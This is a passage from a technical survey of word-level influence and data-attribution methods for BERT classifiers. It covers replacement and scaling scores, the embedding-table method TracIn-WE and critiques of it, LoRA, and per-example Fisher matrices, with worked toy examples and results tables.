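| Replace the word | −1.33 | +0.67 | −0.67 | one gradient for each word |
| Scale its input vector | −2.07 | +0.73 | −1.33 | two backward passes for all words |
| Take its position's share | −1.33 | 0 | −1.33 | none |

Under all three definitions, "good" is the source of the opposition, but the definitions give different results for "dull". Replacement and scaling include a word's effect on the model's error, which all the words share. The position split holds the error fixed and divides only the factor that multiplies it, so its shares always add up to the whole score. The scaled contributions add up to the whole score here only because the weights of the two words cancel, and the replacement contributions add up to half of it.

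### What changes in BERT

The toy model treats each word separately until the last step. In BERT, self-attention mixes the positions in every layer, so after the first layer the vector $a_t$ at the position of "dull" also carries information about "good" and "but". The gradient $g_t$ depends on the other positions too, because later layers pass information from position $t$ to the rest of the text. A position's share of the gradient therefore measures how much of the parameter update passes through that position, which can differ greatly from the effect of the word at that position.

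The classification head uses only the final vector of the classification token, so in the last feed-forward network $g_t$ is zero at every other position. The position split therefore gives that token all the influence that passes through these weights, even though the token is the same in every text. This makes the method a poor fit for influence scores restricted to the top layers, a common way to save computation. The embedding table doesn't have this problem, because its gradient has a separate row for each distinct token.

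The position split also requires the score to be linear in the training gradient. Liu and colleagues' library can first convert each gradient into the step the Adam optimiser would take. That conversion divides by a quantity containing the squared gradient, so the positions' shares no longer add up to the example's score.

Replacement measures the effect of a real edit, but the result depends on the substitute. Deleting a word moves every later word forward by one position, which changes their position vectors. If we delete "but" from "good but dull", the measured effect includes the move of "dull" from third to second place. A substitute symbol keeps the other words in place, but the unknown-word symbol hardly ever occurs in BERT's input because the tokenizer breaks rare words into fragments. The mask symbol is common in pre-training, but BERT can partly predict the word behind it, so some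 of the word's meaning may survive. Meng and colleagues mention an alternative, an all-zero vector, which corresponds to no token. Zhang and colleagues cite a method that averages over plausible substitute words, which avoids unnatural inputs but needs many more evaluations.

An embedding scaled by $1+\epsilon$ isn't the embedding of any word either. The derivative describes what happens when the existing word gets slightly stronger, and it need not predict what happens when the word disappears. Its advantage is speed. With $s = H^{-1}g_{\text{test}}$ and a small step $\alpha$, exchanging the order of the derivatives gives

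$$I_t^{\text{scale}} \approx \frac{1}{\alpha}\left[\, e_t \cdot \frac{\partial \ell_m}{\partial e_t}\bigg|_{\theta + \alpha s} - \; e_t \cdot \frac{\partial \ell_m}{\partial e_t}\bigg|_{\theta} \,\right]$$

One backward pass at each of the two parameter settings gives the scores of all words in the text. Apart from its sign, the product $e_t \cdot \partial\ell/\partial e_t$ has the same form as the saliency score that Han and colleagues computed for words in test inputs. The scaling score therefore measures how much a training word's saliency changes when the parameters move slightly in the direction $s$.

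### From training words to test words

Meng and colleagues designed their replacement score to explain why a classifier relies on a particular word of the test input. They first compute the saliency $w$ of each test word, which is the derivative of the label's probability with respect to the word's embedding, summed over the embedding's entries. They then estimate how a training word affects that saliency:

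$$I(t, w) = -\nabla_\theta w^\top H^{-1}\big(g_m - g_{m_{\setminus t}}\big)$$

This is the replacement formula with $-\nabla_\theta w$ in place of the test gradient. A positive value means the training word increases the saliency of the test word.

For the test sentence "i loved it!", the salient word is "loved", and the most influential training sentences for BERT include "i loved this film". A TreeLSTM, an older type of network, also returned a sentence about a love story, where "love" has a different sense. One review said the best way to enjoy a film was to lower one's expectations, and the model wrongly classified it as positive because of the word "best". The influential training sentences used "best" as praise. A keyword search for "loved" or "best" would have found similar sentences, so these examples, though plausible, are weak evidence that the scores track what the model learned.

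Zhang and colleagues extend replacement from words to spans, which are unbroken stretches of text. They mask the whole span and use the same difference as before. To link a training span to a test span, they mask both:

$$\big(g_{\text{test}\setminus\text{span}} - g_{\text{test}}\big)^\top H^{-1} \big(g_m - g_{m\setminus\text{span}}\big)$$

They also tested Hessian-free versions, which sum gradient dot products over three slightly altered copies of the final model. The models were two RoBERTa-large classifiers that classify the sentiment a review expresses towards one aspect of its subject, such as a restaurant's service or a neighbourhood's safety. A question-answering model extracted the span about each aspect.

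Zhang and colleagues took 200 test reviews from each dataset and checked whether the top ten training examples for each review had the same label as the review. They also measured semantic agreement, the cosine similarity between the training and test spans. On both measures, 100 is perfect agreement.

| Score | Label agreement, restaurants | Label agreement, neighbourhoods | Semantic agreement, restaurants | Semantic agreement, neighbourhoods |
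|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence, whole texts | 21.6 | 53.0 | 14.2 | 4.7 |
| Influence, training span | 25.7 | 41.9 | 17.2 | 4.8 |
| Influence, both spans | 65.4 | 62.0 | 21.7 | 22.5 |
| Dot product, whole texts | 38.2 | 55.9 | 15.9 | 3.1 |
| Dot product, training span | 8.6 | 18.2 | 22.7 | 1.0 |
| Dot product, both spans | 78.0 | 66.7 | 23.9 | 26.2 |

Masking both spans gave the best results throughout, but part of this advantage may come from how the scores and measures are defined. The test gradient has a minus sign in the formula for two spans and a plus sign in the formula for one training span. Examples that rank high under one formula may therefore rank low under the other, which could explain why label agreement is as low as 8.6 in one row and as high as 78.0 in another. The measure of semantic agreement represents a span by how much the text's summary vector changes when the span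 is masked, and it favours the span scores because they compute something similar.

When Zhang and colleagues removed the top-ranked fifth of the restaurant data and retrained, accuracy fell by 16.1 points with the two-span dot product and by 9.8 points with whole-text influence. On the neighbourhood data, whole-text influence did slightly better, with a drop of 10.6 points against 9.2. Zhang and colleagues call these results inconclusive and suspect that retraining is too random to be a reliable measure.

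### Models with a loss for every word

In some language tasks, each word has its own loss and gradient, which makes credit easier to divide among words. A tagging model, for example, labels every word, such as by marking it as part of a person's name. *Influence Functions for Sequence Tagging Models* (2022) uses these separate losses to measure how a segment of labels in a training sentence affects one segment of the output. A language model also has a separate loss for each token it predicts. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) scores each prediction and ranks a document by its highest-scoring tokens rather than by the average over all of them, which improves attribution.

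*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) updates the model in opposite directions on the output to be explained, then measures how much each training token's log-probability differs between the two updated models. The score is the absolute value of this difference, so it can highlight a relevant phrase but can't show whether the phrase is a proponent or an opponent.

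None of these methods carries over directly to a text classifier. A film review has one label and one loss, and its words are only input, which rules out splitting the loss by predicted word. The remaining options are to edit the input, scale it, or divide the gradient by position.

### Do the effects of single words add up?

A list of word scores predicts the effect of changing a phrase only if the effects of single words add up. They don't in "good but dull", where replacing "good" and "dull" separately gives effects that sum to −0.67, but replacing both together removes the review's whole score of −1.33.

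Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned*, measured this on a much larger model. Their setting was instruction tuning, in which a language model learns from prompts paired with written responses. They used 200 mathematics problems and Llama-3.2-3B, a model with about three billion parameters, after a short round of fine-tuning. For a set $M$ of prompt tokens and one response token $j$, they computed

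$$\beta_{M,j} = v^\top \big[\,g_j(P) - g_j(P \setminus M)\,\big]$$

Here $g_j(P)$ is the gradient, restricted to the last four layers, of the loss on response token $j$ given the prompt $P$. $P \setminus M$ is the prompt with the tokens in $M$ replaced so that its length stays the same. The fixed direction $v$ comes mainly from the gradient of the loss on held-out problems. This is the replacement score with a dot product in place of the inverse Hessian.

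Wu and colleagues then compared the joint effect $\beta_{M,j}$ with the sum of the single-token effects, across all response tokens. Their error measure divides the total absolute difference between the two by the total of their absolute values, so it runs from 0 to 1. The last column shows how many of the response tokens in the top quarter by joint effect are also in the top quarter by the sum.

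| Prompt tokens changed | Error | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap in top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 82% |
| 32 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 60% |
| 10% of the prompt | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 72% |
| 50% of the prompt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 61% |
| 90% of the prompt | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 55% |

The error in "good but dull" is 0.33 because the sum is half the joint effect. An error of 0.62 would result if the sum were about four times the joint effect, or about a quarter of it, for every response token. Adding up single-token effects therefore approximates the joint effect fairly well for two tokens but poorly for 32. Even with 32 tokens, the overlap in the top quarter is well above the 25% expected by chance.

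Measuring the replacement effects exactly requires a new gradient for every changed token, so Wu and colleagues also tried a shortcut. They multiplied the attention weight from each response token to a prompt token by the alignment of the response token's gradient with $v$, then summed over the response tokens kept for training. The resulting prompt-token scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the summed replacement effects. Attention weights alone had a correlation of −0.05, so they are almost no help in predicting a word's effect on training.

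These measurements apply only partly to text classifiers. The rank correlations in the table compare response tokens with each other, but a classifier has only a single label, so the error in the size of the effect is more relevant. Wu and colleagues also chose the changed tokens at random, while someone explaining a classifier would usually want to test a phrase such as "not good", whose words depend on each other more than two random words do. Masking the whole phrase at once, as Zhang and colleagues do, avoids assuming that the words' effects add up. This requires one extra gradient for every phrase tested, and a text of 30 words contains 465 possible spans.

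## The embedding table as a place to measure influence

Using the embedding table's gradient to attribute influence to individual words takes less compute than masking the words one by one, because the gradient already has a separate row for each token. Several influence methods nevertheless leave out the embedding layer.

### One row of gradient per token

Let $E_w$ be the table's row for token $w$ and $e_i$ the vector looked up at position $i$. The gradient for the row adds up what back-propagation delivers to the positions where the token occurs:

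$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial E_w} = \sum_{i:\, x_i = w} \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial e_i}$$

The gradient for a token's row in the embedding table is zero if the token doesn't occur in the text. In BERT-base, a text of 128 tokens has nonzero gradients in at most 128 of the table's 30,000 rows, or 0.4% of its 23 million values. The gradients of two texts overlap only in the rows of tokens they share. Every pair of texts shares at least the classification token and the separator token, which BERT's tokenizer adds at the start and end.

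Curvature is a bigger problem, because the exact Hessian of the table alone would have about 530 trillion entries. K-FAC replaces it with one factor for the layer's inputs and one for its output gradients. But the input at each position is a vector of 30,000 entries, all zero except for a single 1, so the input factor is 30,000 by 30,000. That is about 1,500 times as many entries as the input factor for a 768-wide layer.

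This obstacle is smaller than it looks. Multiplying such a vector by its own transpose gives a matrix with a single non-zero entry, on the diagonal. The averaged factor is therefore diagonal and contains only the relative frequency $f_w$ of each token. Without damping, the K-FAC score for this layer would be

$$\sum_{w} \frac{1}{f_w} \left(\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{test}}}{\partial E_w}\right)^{\!\top} S^{-1}\, \frac{\partial \ell_m}{\partial E_w}$$

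where $S$ is the 768-by-768 factor for the output gradients. This takes little computation and gives rare shared words more weight. Software that stores the input factor as a full matrix can't exploit the shortcut.

Some language models, including GPT-2, also use the embedding table as their output layer, where it turns the final vectors into scores for the next token. The softmax gives every token in the vocabulary some probability, so every text produces a gradient in every row. BERT reuses its table this way only when it predicts masked tokens in pre-training. A fine-tuned classifier has its own head instead, so its embedding gradients stay sparse.

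### Methods that leave the table out

The 2023 work that brought EK-FAC to large language models computed influence only for the feed-forward weights and treated the embeddings and attention weights as fixed, because feed-forward weights make up most of such a model and earlier research had traced factual knowledge to them. The first reason is weaker for BERT-base, where feed-forward weights are only about half of the parameters. Sindlinger and colleagues also omit the embedding table from their K-FAC factors, along with the output layer, and give no reason for either choice.

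Matena and Raffel changed their approach between two versions of NPEFF, their method for factoring per-example Fisher matrices. In the later version, which they applied to a language model with 360 million parameters, they ignored the embedding and layer-normalisation parameters to focus on the processing inside the model. They left which parameters to include for future work.

The first version used BERT-base and apparently included the embedding table. Matena and Raffel count about 330 million entries per example for a three-class inference task, which matches three full gradients of 110 million entries each. They kept only the 65,536 largest entries per example, then dropped any parameter with non-zero entries in fewer than 14 of the 50,000 examples. That last step removes the rows of very rare words, but rows of more common words could remain. A component might then group texts because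 they share a word rather than because the model processes them alike.

### Gradients that cancel out

Yeh and colleagues take the opposite view. They argue that the embedding table is a better place to measure influence than the head, which many methods use because it has so few parameters. Their argument starts from a cancellation effect, which they measure for any group of weights $W$ with the ratio

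$$C(W) = \frac{\sum_c \sum_m \eta_c \left\lVert \partial \ell_m / \partial W_c \right\rVert}{\sum_c \left\lVert W_{c+1} - W_c \right\rVert}$$

Here $c$ runs over the saved checkpoints, $m$ runs over the training examples, and $\eta_c$ is the learning rate at checkpoint $c$. The numerator adds up the sizes of the individual examples' updates to the weights, and the denominator measures how far the weights move. A high ratio means the examples' updates mostly cancel. TracIn, which takes the dot product of two examples' gradients, can then give many examples large scores through weights that contributed little to what the model learned.

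An intercept in the toy model of eight reviews has this effect. Suppose we add one parameter $b$ to the score of every review and train on all eight reviews at once, starting from zero. The errors on "good" and "dull" reviews mirror each other, so the gradients for $b$ sum to zero at every step and $b$ never moves. But each review still has a gradient for $b$, equal to the model's error on it. This changes the gradient dot products with a positive "good" test review:

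| Training review | Without intercept | With intercept |
|---|---|---|
| good, positive | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| good, negative | −0.1875 | −0.375 |
| dull, negative | 0 | −0.0625 |
| dull, positive | 0 | 0.1875 |

The badly fitted "dull" review is now the strongest proponent, although the fitted probability for "good" still depends only on the "good" reviews. Using an inverse Hessian with very light damping would return the "dull" reviews' scores to nearly zero, so the error in this example comes from leaving the Hessian out.

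Yeh and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small convolutional network that they trained from scratch on AG News. Apart from the embedding table, the network had 21,222 parameters. Of these, 102 were biases, the equivalent of the intercept. The biases received slightly more total gradient than all the weights together but moved a sixth as far. Their cancellation ratio was 16,789, compared with 2,555 for the weights.

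Removal tests for proponents and opponents measured the effect of leaving the biases out of the score. Each result is the change in the probability of the correct class, averaged over several numbers of removed examples. A good score should give a clearly negative result for proponents and a clearly positive one for opponents. Leaving the biases out improved the results from −0.036 to −0.065 for proponents and from +0.011 to +0.046 for opponents.

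They then computed TracIn scores from one layer at a time, without biases. The second column in the table gives the average cosine similarity between the gradients of two examples.

| Layer used | Gradient similarity | Cancellation ratio | Proponents removed | Opponents removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding table | 0.035 | 1,863 | −0.077 | +0.045 |
| Second layer | 0.075 | 2,019 | −0.075 | +0.022 |
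| Third layer | 0.21 | 3,126 | +0.012 | +0.006 |
| Last layer | 0.23 | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All layers | | 2,368 | −0.065 | +0.046 |

Yeh and colleagues attribute the pattern to shared logic in the later layers, which represent different texts in similar terms and so produce gradients that overlap more. The results are stronger evidence against the later layers than for the embedding table, because the second layer did almost as well at finding proponents and using all layers did as well at finding opponents. With only four layers, the experiment also can't separate the effect of cancellation from that of depth. Gradient similarity in the embedding table is low partly because two news items have few words in common.

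### A score that adds up over shared words

TracIn-WE, the method that Yeh and colleagues propose, is TracIn restricted to the embedding table. Because a row's gradient is zero for any text without that token, the dot product reduces to a sum over the tokens that both texts contain. With positive scores for proponents, and for a single checkpoint, it is

$$\text{TracIn-WE}(m, \text{test}) = \sum_{w \,\in\, m \,\cap\, \text{test}} \left(\frac{\partial \ell_m}{\partial E_w}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial \ell_{\text{test}}}{\partial E_w}$$

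Each term is one shared word's contribution, and the terms sum exactly to the score. A word that occurs in only one of the texts contributes nothing directly, though it can affect the gradients of the other words.

The gradient for a word depends on the rest of the text because it has passed back through every layer, even though the formula looks like word matching. Yeh and colleagues illustrate this with the word "not" in a natural language inference model. They compare its gradient in "I do not like him", from a pair labelled entailment, with its gradient in three other sentences. The dot product is 0.34 for "I do not like to read", also from a pair labelled entailment, and −0.12 for "I do not hate burying myself in books", from a pair labelled contradiction. It is −0.05 for a sentence with "not only", where the word doesn't negate anything.

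In another example, one training comment influences two test comments through different words. The training comment, labelled non-toxic, complains that someone is "too lazy to fix tags" and ends with "end it. kill it now." Both test comments are labelled toxic. One tells the reader "you are too lazy to remember anything". The other mentions "the lazy days of summer" and then politely urges the reader to end their life.

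| Shared token | "Too lazy" comment | "Lazy days" comment |
|---|---|---|
| lazy | −7.6 | −0.25 |
| end | −0.3 | −3.12 |
| to | −0.15 | +0.54 |
| you | −0.3 | +0.25 |
| too | −0.3 | does not occur |
| start token | −0.28 | −0.17 |
| separator token | −0.07 | −0.23 |
| Published total | −9.2 | −3.45 |

The training comment is an opponent of both predictions, as expected from its label. "Lazy" contributes thirty times as much when the test comment uses it as an insult as when it describes summer days. "End" contributes mainly when both texts use it in connection with killing. The listed contributions sum to −9.0 and −2.98, which leaves a small part of each total unaccounted for.

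TracIn-WE needs much less computation than word-level scores that require editing the text, since one gradient per text yields all the contributions. It is slower per pair of texts than a score from the last layer. On the convolutional network, scoring one pair took 0.4 milliseconds, about 50 times as long. For long texts, Yeh and colleagues keep only the ten positions with the largest gradients, which also prevents unimportant words from accumulating a large contribution through repetition.

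### Removal tests on BERT

Yeh and colleagues compared TracIn-WE with scores from the head in removal tests on three tasks. For toxicity and AG News, they fine-tuned a small BERT on 50,000 examples and removed 10 to 100 of them at a time, retraining ten times for each setting. For MNLI, they used BERT-base and the full training set and removed 20 to 5,000 examples, which took 19,800 fine-tuning runs. They repeated the toxicity test with RoBERTa.

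Each cell gives the average change in the probability of the correct class after removing proponents, then after removing opponents. Empty cells are untested combinations.

| Score | Toxicity | AG News | MNLI | Toxicity, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function, head | −0.008 / +0.014 | −0.018 / +0.033 | | −0.011 / +0.023 |
| Representer points | −0.008 / +0.021 | −0.016 / +0.028 | | −0.004 / +0.012 |
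| TracIn, head | −0.013 / +0.023 | −0.021 / +0.028 | +0.006 / +0.026 | +0.001 / +0.003 |
| TracIn-WE | −0.100 / +0.149 | −0.166 / +0.130 | | −0.030 / +0.033 |
| TracIn-WE, ten positions | −0.099 / +0.151 | −0.174 / +0.131 | −0.198 / +0.169 | −0.038 / +0.030 |
| Word matching | −0.067 / +0.063 | −0.090 / +0.072 | −0.004 / +0.005 | −0.001 / +0.006 |
| Start and separator tokens only | +0.016 / +0.014 | −0.017 / +0.023 | | −0.001 / +0.010 |

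On the first three tasks, the embedding scores have several times the effect of any score from the head. The standard deviations are at most 0.007 for toxicity and AG News and at most 0.026 for MNLI, so chance can't explain the difference. The RoBERTa result is much weaker. There, the embedding scores' advantage over the head's influence function lies within the range of the standard deviations, 0.013 to 0.027.

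The word-matching baseline keeps TracIn's loss terms but replaces summary-vector similarity with TF-IDF, which counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight. On toxicity and AG News, it had between 40% and 70% of TracIn-WE's effect and easily beat every score computed from the head. Much of the improvement on these two tasks may come from finding texts with the same distinctive words. On MNLI, word matching had almost no effect, while TracIn-WE had its largest effect. A single negation can reverse an MNLI label, so the contextual information in the gradients matters more there.

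The head did poorly partly because badly fitted examples dominated its rankings, as in several earlier studies. In the toxicity data, 49 of the top 100 examples by TracIn on the head were also in the top 100 by the training example's loss term alone. One training comment appeared among the 20 strongest proponents or opponents for 39 of 40 test comments.

The experiment's small BERT and its optimizer limit how far the results apply to an ordinary BERT classifier. The model has only two layers and vectors of 128 values, so the embedding table contains about nine-tenths of its parameters, compared with a fifth in BERT-base. This favours a score that uses the table, although it doesn't affect the MNLI result, which used BERT-base. The researchers also trained with stochastic gradient descent and momentum, which fits TracIn's assumptions better than Adam does. On BERT, they compared the table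 only with the head, so a middle layer might have done better.

Another experiment tested the influence assigned to single words. Yeh and colleagues took 40 toxicity comments that the model had narrowly misclassified. Retraining on unchanged data corrected the mistake 30% of the time. Removing the 50 strongest opponents before retraining raised the correction rate to 73% with TracIn-WE, but only to 33% with an influence function on the head. Instead of removing comments, they then replaced only the most harmful word in each of the top 200 opponents with a padding token. This corrected 70% of the mistakes with TracIn-WE and 30% with the head's influence function, for which they chose the word by its gradient. The model's overall accuracy hardly changed. Few other word-level methods have passed a test that involves editing the words and retraining the model.

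### Texts without shared words

Yeh and colleagues argue that TracIn-WE can detect influence between texts that express the same thing in different words, because all texts share the start and separator tokens, whose gradients also depend on the rest of the text. In the inference model, the gradient dot product for these tokens was 1.15 between a pair of texts about disliking someone and a pair about disliking reading, which have no ordinary words in common. It was −0.05 between the first pair and a pair about learning to play the piano.

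They tested the reply on toxicity by considering, for each test comment, only the 5,000 training comments with the least word overlap. In one version they froze the embedding table during fine-tuning, and in the other they trained it as usual. The cells again give the effects of removing proponents and opponents.

| Score | Embeddings frozen | Embeddings trained |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn, head | −0.006 / +0.010 | +0.001 / −0.013 |
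| TracIn-WE | −0.018 / +0.026 | +0.002 / −0.003 |
| TracIn-WE without common tokens | +0.003 / +0.001 | +0.006 / −0.004 |
| Start and separator tokens only | −0.008 / +0.015 | not tested |

With frozen embeddings, TracIn-WE still found some influential comments, but its effect was less than a fifth of that in the main experiment. Removing the common tokens from the score eliminated the effect. Using only the start and separator tokens produced about half the effect, so other frequent tokens, such as punctuation and stop words, must also contribute.

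With trained embeddings, no method worked. Yeh and colleagues suggest that two words with similar vectors can become less similar when training changes only one of them, whereas frozen vectors stay similar and let influence pass from one word to the other. If so, comments without shared words have little influence on each other in ordinary fine-tuning, and the methods had little to find. But the results would look the same if such influence existed and every method missed it. Either way, the start and separator tokens resolve the objection only for models with frozen embeddings.

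### Do middle layers do better?

*First is Not Really Better Than Last* (Vitel and Chhabra, 2025) disputes both the cancellation argument and the choice of the embedding table. Vitel and Chhabra fine-tuned RoBERTa-large and three larger language models with LoRA on eight GLUE tasks, using up to 4,500 training examples per task and flipping a fifth of the labels. For each layer, they scored each training example by its influence on a whole validation set, removed the lowest-scoring 30%, retrained, and measured accuracy.

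The embedding table had the least cancellation. Its average ratio at a single checkpoint was 2.2 in RoBERTa-large, compared with 8.5 to 10.5 in the other layers. But a low ratio hardly predicted accuracy after filtering, with rank correlations from −0.4 to 0.3. A ratio can also be low simply because only one training text contains a word, so no other text's gradient can cancel its gradient in that word's row. The median parameter in RoBERTa's table had a ratio of exactly 1, meaning no cancellation.

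Vitel and Chhabra also prove that adding a weight with high cancellation can make it easier to tell a noisy example from a clean one. The toy model shows why. At the end of training, the gradients from the three positive "good" reviews and the negative one cancel out, so the weight for "good" stops moving and its cancellation ratio is infinite. But this weight is what separates the negative review from the other three. The ratio can't distinguish opposing gradients that carry useful information, as in this weight, from those that are noise, as in the intercept.

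The next table shows how often TracIn scores from one part of the model led to higher accuracy than scores from another, for the same task, checkpoint and random seed.

| Part of the model | RoBERTa-large | Llama-3.2 1B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole embedding table | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Shared tokens only | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Shared tokens, ten largest gradients | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
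| First quarter of the layers | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Second quarter | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Third quarter | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Last quarter | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Head | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The head came last or joint last in every model, which supports half of Yeh and colleagues' claim. The embedding table was the best choice for RoBERTa-large, the model closest to BERT, and one of its variants came first or second in every model. Small differences mean little here, because the first two rows differ by up to 0.11 when they should be identical in exact arithmetic. They should match because embedding rows for tokens that appear in only one text add nothing to the dot product.

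Most of the evidence for using other layers comes from other scores. With DataInf, which was too computationally demanding to run on the embedding table, the last quarter of RoBERTa-large did best, and the first half did best in the larger models. With the gradient cosine, the third and fourth quarters did best in RoBERTa-large. No single layer is therefore best for every score and model. In Llama, no layer or score beat removing examples at random, so its rankings are weaker evidence.

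The head's poor results also depend on how one combines the scores. Vitel and Chhabra tried a scheme in which each validation example votes against the training examples it ranks lowest, so that a few very large scores can't dominate. TracIn on the head then rose from 12th to 1st among the configurations for Mistral, and from 10th to 2nd for RoBERTa-large. The head evidently contains useful information that averaging hides. But voting over many validation examples can't help someone who wants to explain a single prediction.

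The two papers also measure different things. Finding mislabelled data that lowers overall accuracy doesn't require knowing which texts produced a particular prediction. Vitel and Chhabra's results undermine cancellation as a guide to choosing layers, but they don't overturn the removal results for single predictions on MNLI. A removal test that compares all of BERT's layers on single predictions would settle the matter.

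### When LoRA leaves the table untrained

Standard LoRA keeps the embedding table fixed, so the table contributes nothing to an influence function over the trained parameters. It also contributes nothing to TracIn scores, because TracIn measures an example's influence only through the parameter changes that example caused.

Back-propagation can still compute a gradient for the frozen embedding table. Vitel and Chhabra used this gradient in all their experiments, and Yeh and colleagues used it in the frozen version of their low-overlap test. The resulting score describes how the test loss would respond if a training step on the example had been allowed to move the vectors of the shared words. It is best understood as a measure of how similarly the model treats those words in the training and test texts. The score can still be broken down by word, but the breakdown no longer describes a path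 by which the training example changed the model.

The frozen table can still be useful, as its results with TracIn on RoBERTa-large show, but the trained matrices are a better-grounded alternative. Across the four models, Vitel and Chhabra found the most flipped labels with the gradients of LoRA's $B$ matrix in the value projection, the part of attention that produces the vectors to be mixed. These gradients have no separate row for each word, so crediting words again requires editing the text or splitting the gradient by position. The evidence for frozen embeddings with LoRA comes from filtering out bad labels, and neither paper tests whether word-level credit from these embeddings predicts the effect of changing a word.

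## The Fisher matrix of a single example

The per-example Fisher matrix (PEF) measures how much a model's predicted probabilities for a single text change when the parameters change slightly. The text need not be in the training data, unlike with an influence score, which connects a prediction to a training example. Fisher decompositions split a large collection of PEFs into shared components.

### From small parameter changes to KL divergence

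Let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gives to label $k$ on text $x$, and let $u_k = \nabla_\theta \ln p_k$ be the gradient of its logarithm. Matena and Raffel define the PEF as

$$F(x) = \sum_k p_k\, u_k u_k^\top$$

Each $u_k u_k^\top$ is an outer product, a square matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the product of the $i$-th and $j$-th entries of $u_k$. The sum includes a term for every possible label, weighted by the probability the model assigns to that label, so it does not depend on the true label.

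Suppose that the parameters change by a small vector $\delta$. The KL divergence between the old and new predictions is the average fall in log-probability, weighted by the old probabilities. Expanding each log-probability to second order gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx -\Big(\sum_k p_k u_k\Big)^{\!\top}\delta \;-\; \frac12\,\delta^\top\Big(\sum_k p_k \nabla^2 \ln p_k\Big)\,\delta$$

The first sum is zero. Each $p_k u_k$ equals $\nabla p_k$, and these gradients cancel because the probabilities always add up to 1. For the second sum, differentiating the logarithm twice gives

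$$p_k \nabla^2 \ln p_k = \nabla^2 p_k - p_k\, u_k u_k^\top$$

The terms $\nabla^2 p_k$ cancel for the same reason, which leaves $-F(x)$. Therefore

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \frac12\, \delta^\top F(x)\, \delta$$

In the toy model, a "good" review has a 0.75 probability of being positive. Along the "good" axis, the gradient of the log-probability is +0.25 for the positive label and −0.75 for the negative one. The only non-zero entry of the PEF is therefore

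$$0.75 \times 0.25^2 + 0.25 \times 0.75^2 = 0.1875$$

Setting the weight for "good" to zero changes it by −1.10. The formula predicts a divergence of 0.113, and the true value is 0.131. For a step a tenth as long, the prediction is 0.00113 and the true value is 0.00115, so the error shrinks from about 14% to about 2%.

The training set doesn't appear in the definition either and affects a PEF only through the final parameters, so researchers can compute PEFs for texts the model has never seen. For example, Matena and Raffel fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and computed PEFs for 50,000 pairs from SNLI. In the toy model, training on a thousand copies of every review gives the same weights and the same PEFs, but deleting one copy of a review has about a thousandth of the effect that deleting the review had before. PEFs can therefore describe how the trained model processes a text, but not which training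 examples are responsible.

### One row for each class

A full PEF for BERT-base has as many entries as the Hessian, about 12 quadrillion. Fortunately, a classifier with few classes needs only a few vectors to represent it exactly. If $A$ is the matrix whose rows are $a_k = \sqrt{p_k}\,u_k$, one for each of the $C$ classes, then

$$F(x) = A^\top A$$

For a three-class task, $A$ has three rows of 110 million entries. Even these three rows contain some redundancy, because

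$$\sum_k \sqrt{p_k}\; a_k = \sum_k p_k u_k = 0$$

Softmax probabilities are never exactly zero, so each row is a linear combination of the others. The rank of the PEF, which is the number of independent directions it contains, is therefore at most $C-1$. For a three-class MNLI classifier, the rank is at most two. To second order, a parameter change affects the prediction for a given text only through its component in a single plane of the 110-million-dimensional parameter space.

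With two classes, the rank is at most one. Let $s$ be the score of the positive class minus that of the negative class, so that the probability of the positive class is $p = \sigma(s)$, and let $v = \nabla_\theta s$. The gradients of the two log-probabilities are $(1-p)\,v$ and $-p\,v$, and the PEF becomes

$$F(x) = p(1-p)^2\, vv^\top + (1-p)\,p^2\, vv^\top = p(1-p)\, vv^\top$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when the model is undecided and close to zero when it is nearly certain. Matena and Raffel scale each PEF to unit Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) to remove such differences in size, because otherwise a few outliers had too much effect on the components. The scaled PEF is $vv^\top / \lVert v \rVert^2$. The outer product of the loss gradient with itself, scaled the same way, gives the same matrix for either label.

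The scaled PEF therefore carries the same information as the gradient's direction, except for its sign, because $v$ and $-v$ have the same outer product. Summing the entrywise products of two scaled PEFs gives the squared cosine of the two gradients. In the toy model, a positive and a negative "good" review have a gradient cosine of −1 but identical PEFs. PEFs therefore can't distinguish a proponent from an opponent, although they can show that two texts depend on the same parameters.

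### What a third class adds

With three classes, a single gradient no longer determines the PEF. Let $J$ contain the derivatives of the class scores with respect to the parameters, as before, and let $p$ now be the vector of predicted probabilities. Then $u_k = J^\top(e_k - p)$, where $e_k$ has a 1 for class $k$ and 0 elsewhere, and

$$F(x) = J^\top S J, \qquad S = \operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^\top$$

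Suppose a model gives a sentence pair a probability of 0.8 for entailment, 0.1 for neutral and 0.1 for contradiction. The matrix $S$ then has two eigenvectors with non-zero eigenvalues. The first, $(2, -1, -1)$, contrasts entailment with the other two labels and has an eigenvalue of 0.24. The second, $(0, 1, -1)$, contrasts neutral with contradiction and has an eigenvalue of 0.1. The gradient for the predicted label, entailment, uses only $(0.2, -0.1, -0.1)$, which is a multiple of the first eigenvector. The PEF uses both eigenvectors, so it also captures how the model chooses between neutral and contradiction.

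Matena and Raffel used GPT-2 Medium as a classifier to compare components found from PEFs with components found from the gradient of the predicted label alone. For each component, they checked whether the 16 texts that used it most all had the same prediction. On SST-2, which has two classes, they did for 67.0% of the components from each source. On Yahoo Answers questions with ten topics, they did for 16.9% of the components from PEFs and 95.1% of those from gradients, so the gradient components mostly grouped questions by predicted topic. These results agree with the algebra, although sharing a prediction is only one property of a component, and equal percentages don't prove that the two sets of components were the same.

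### The average PEF and the Hessian

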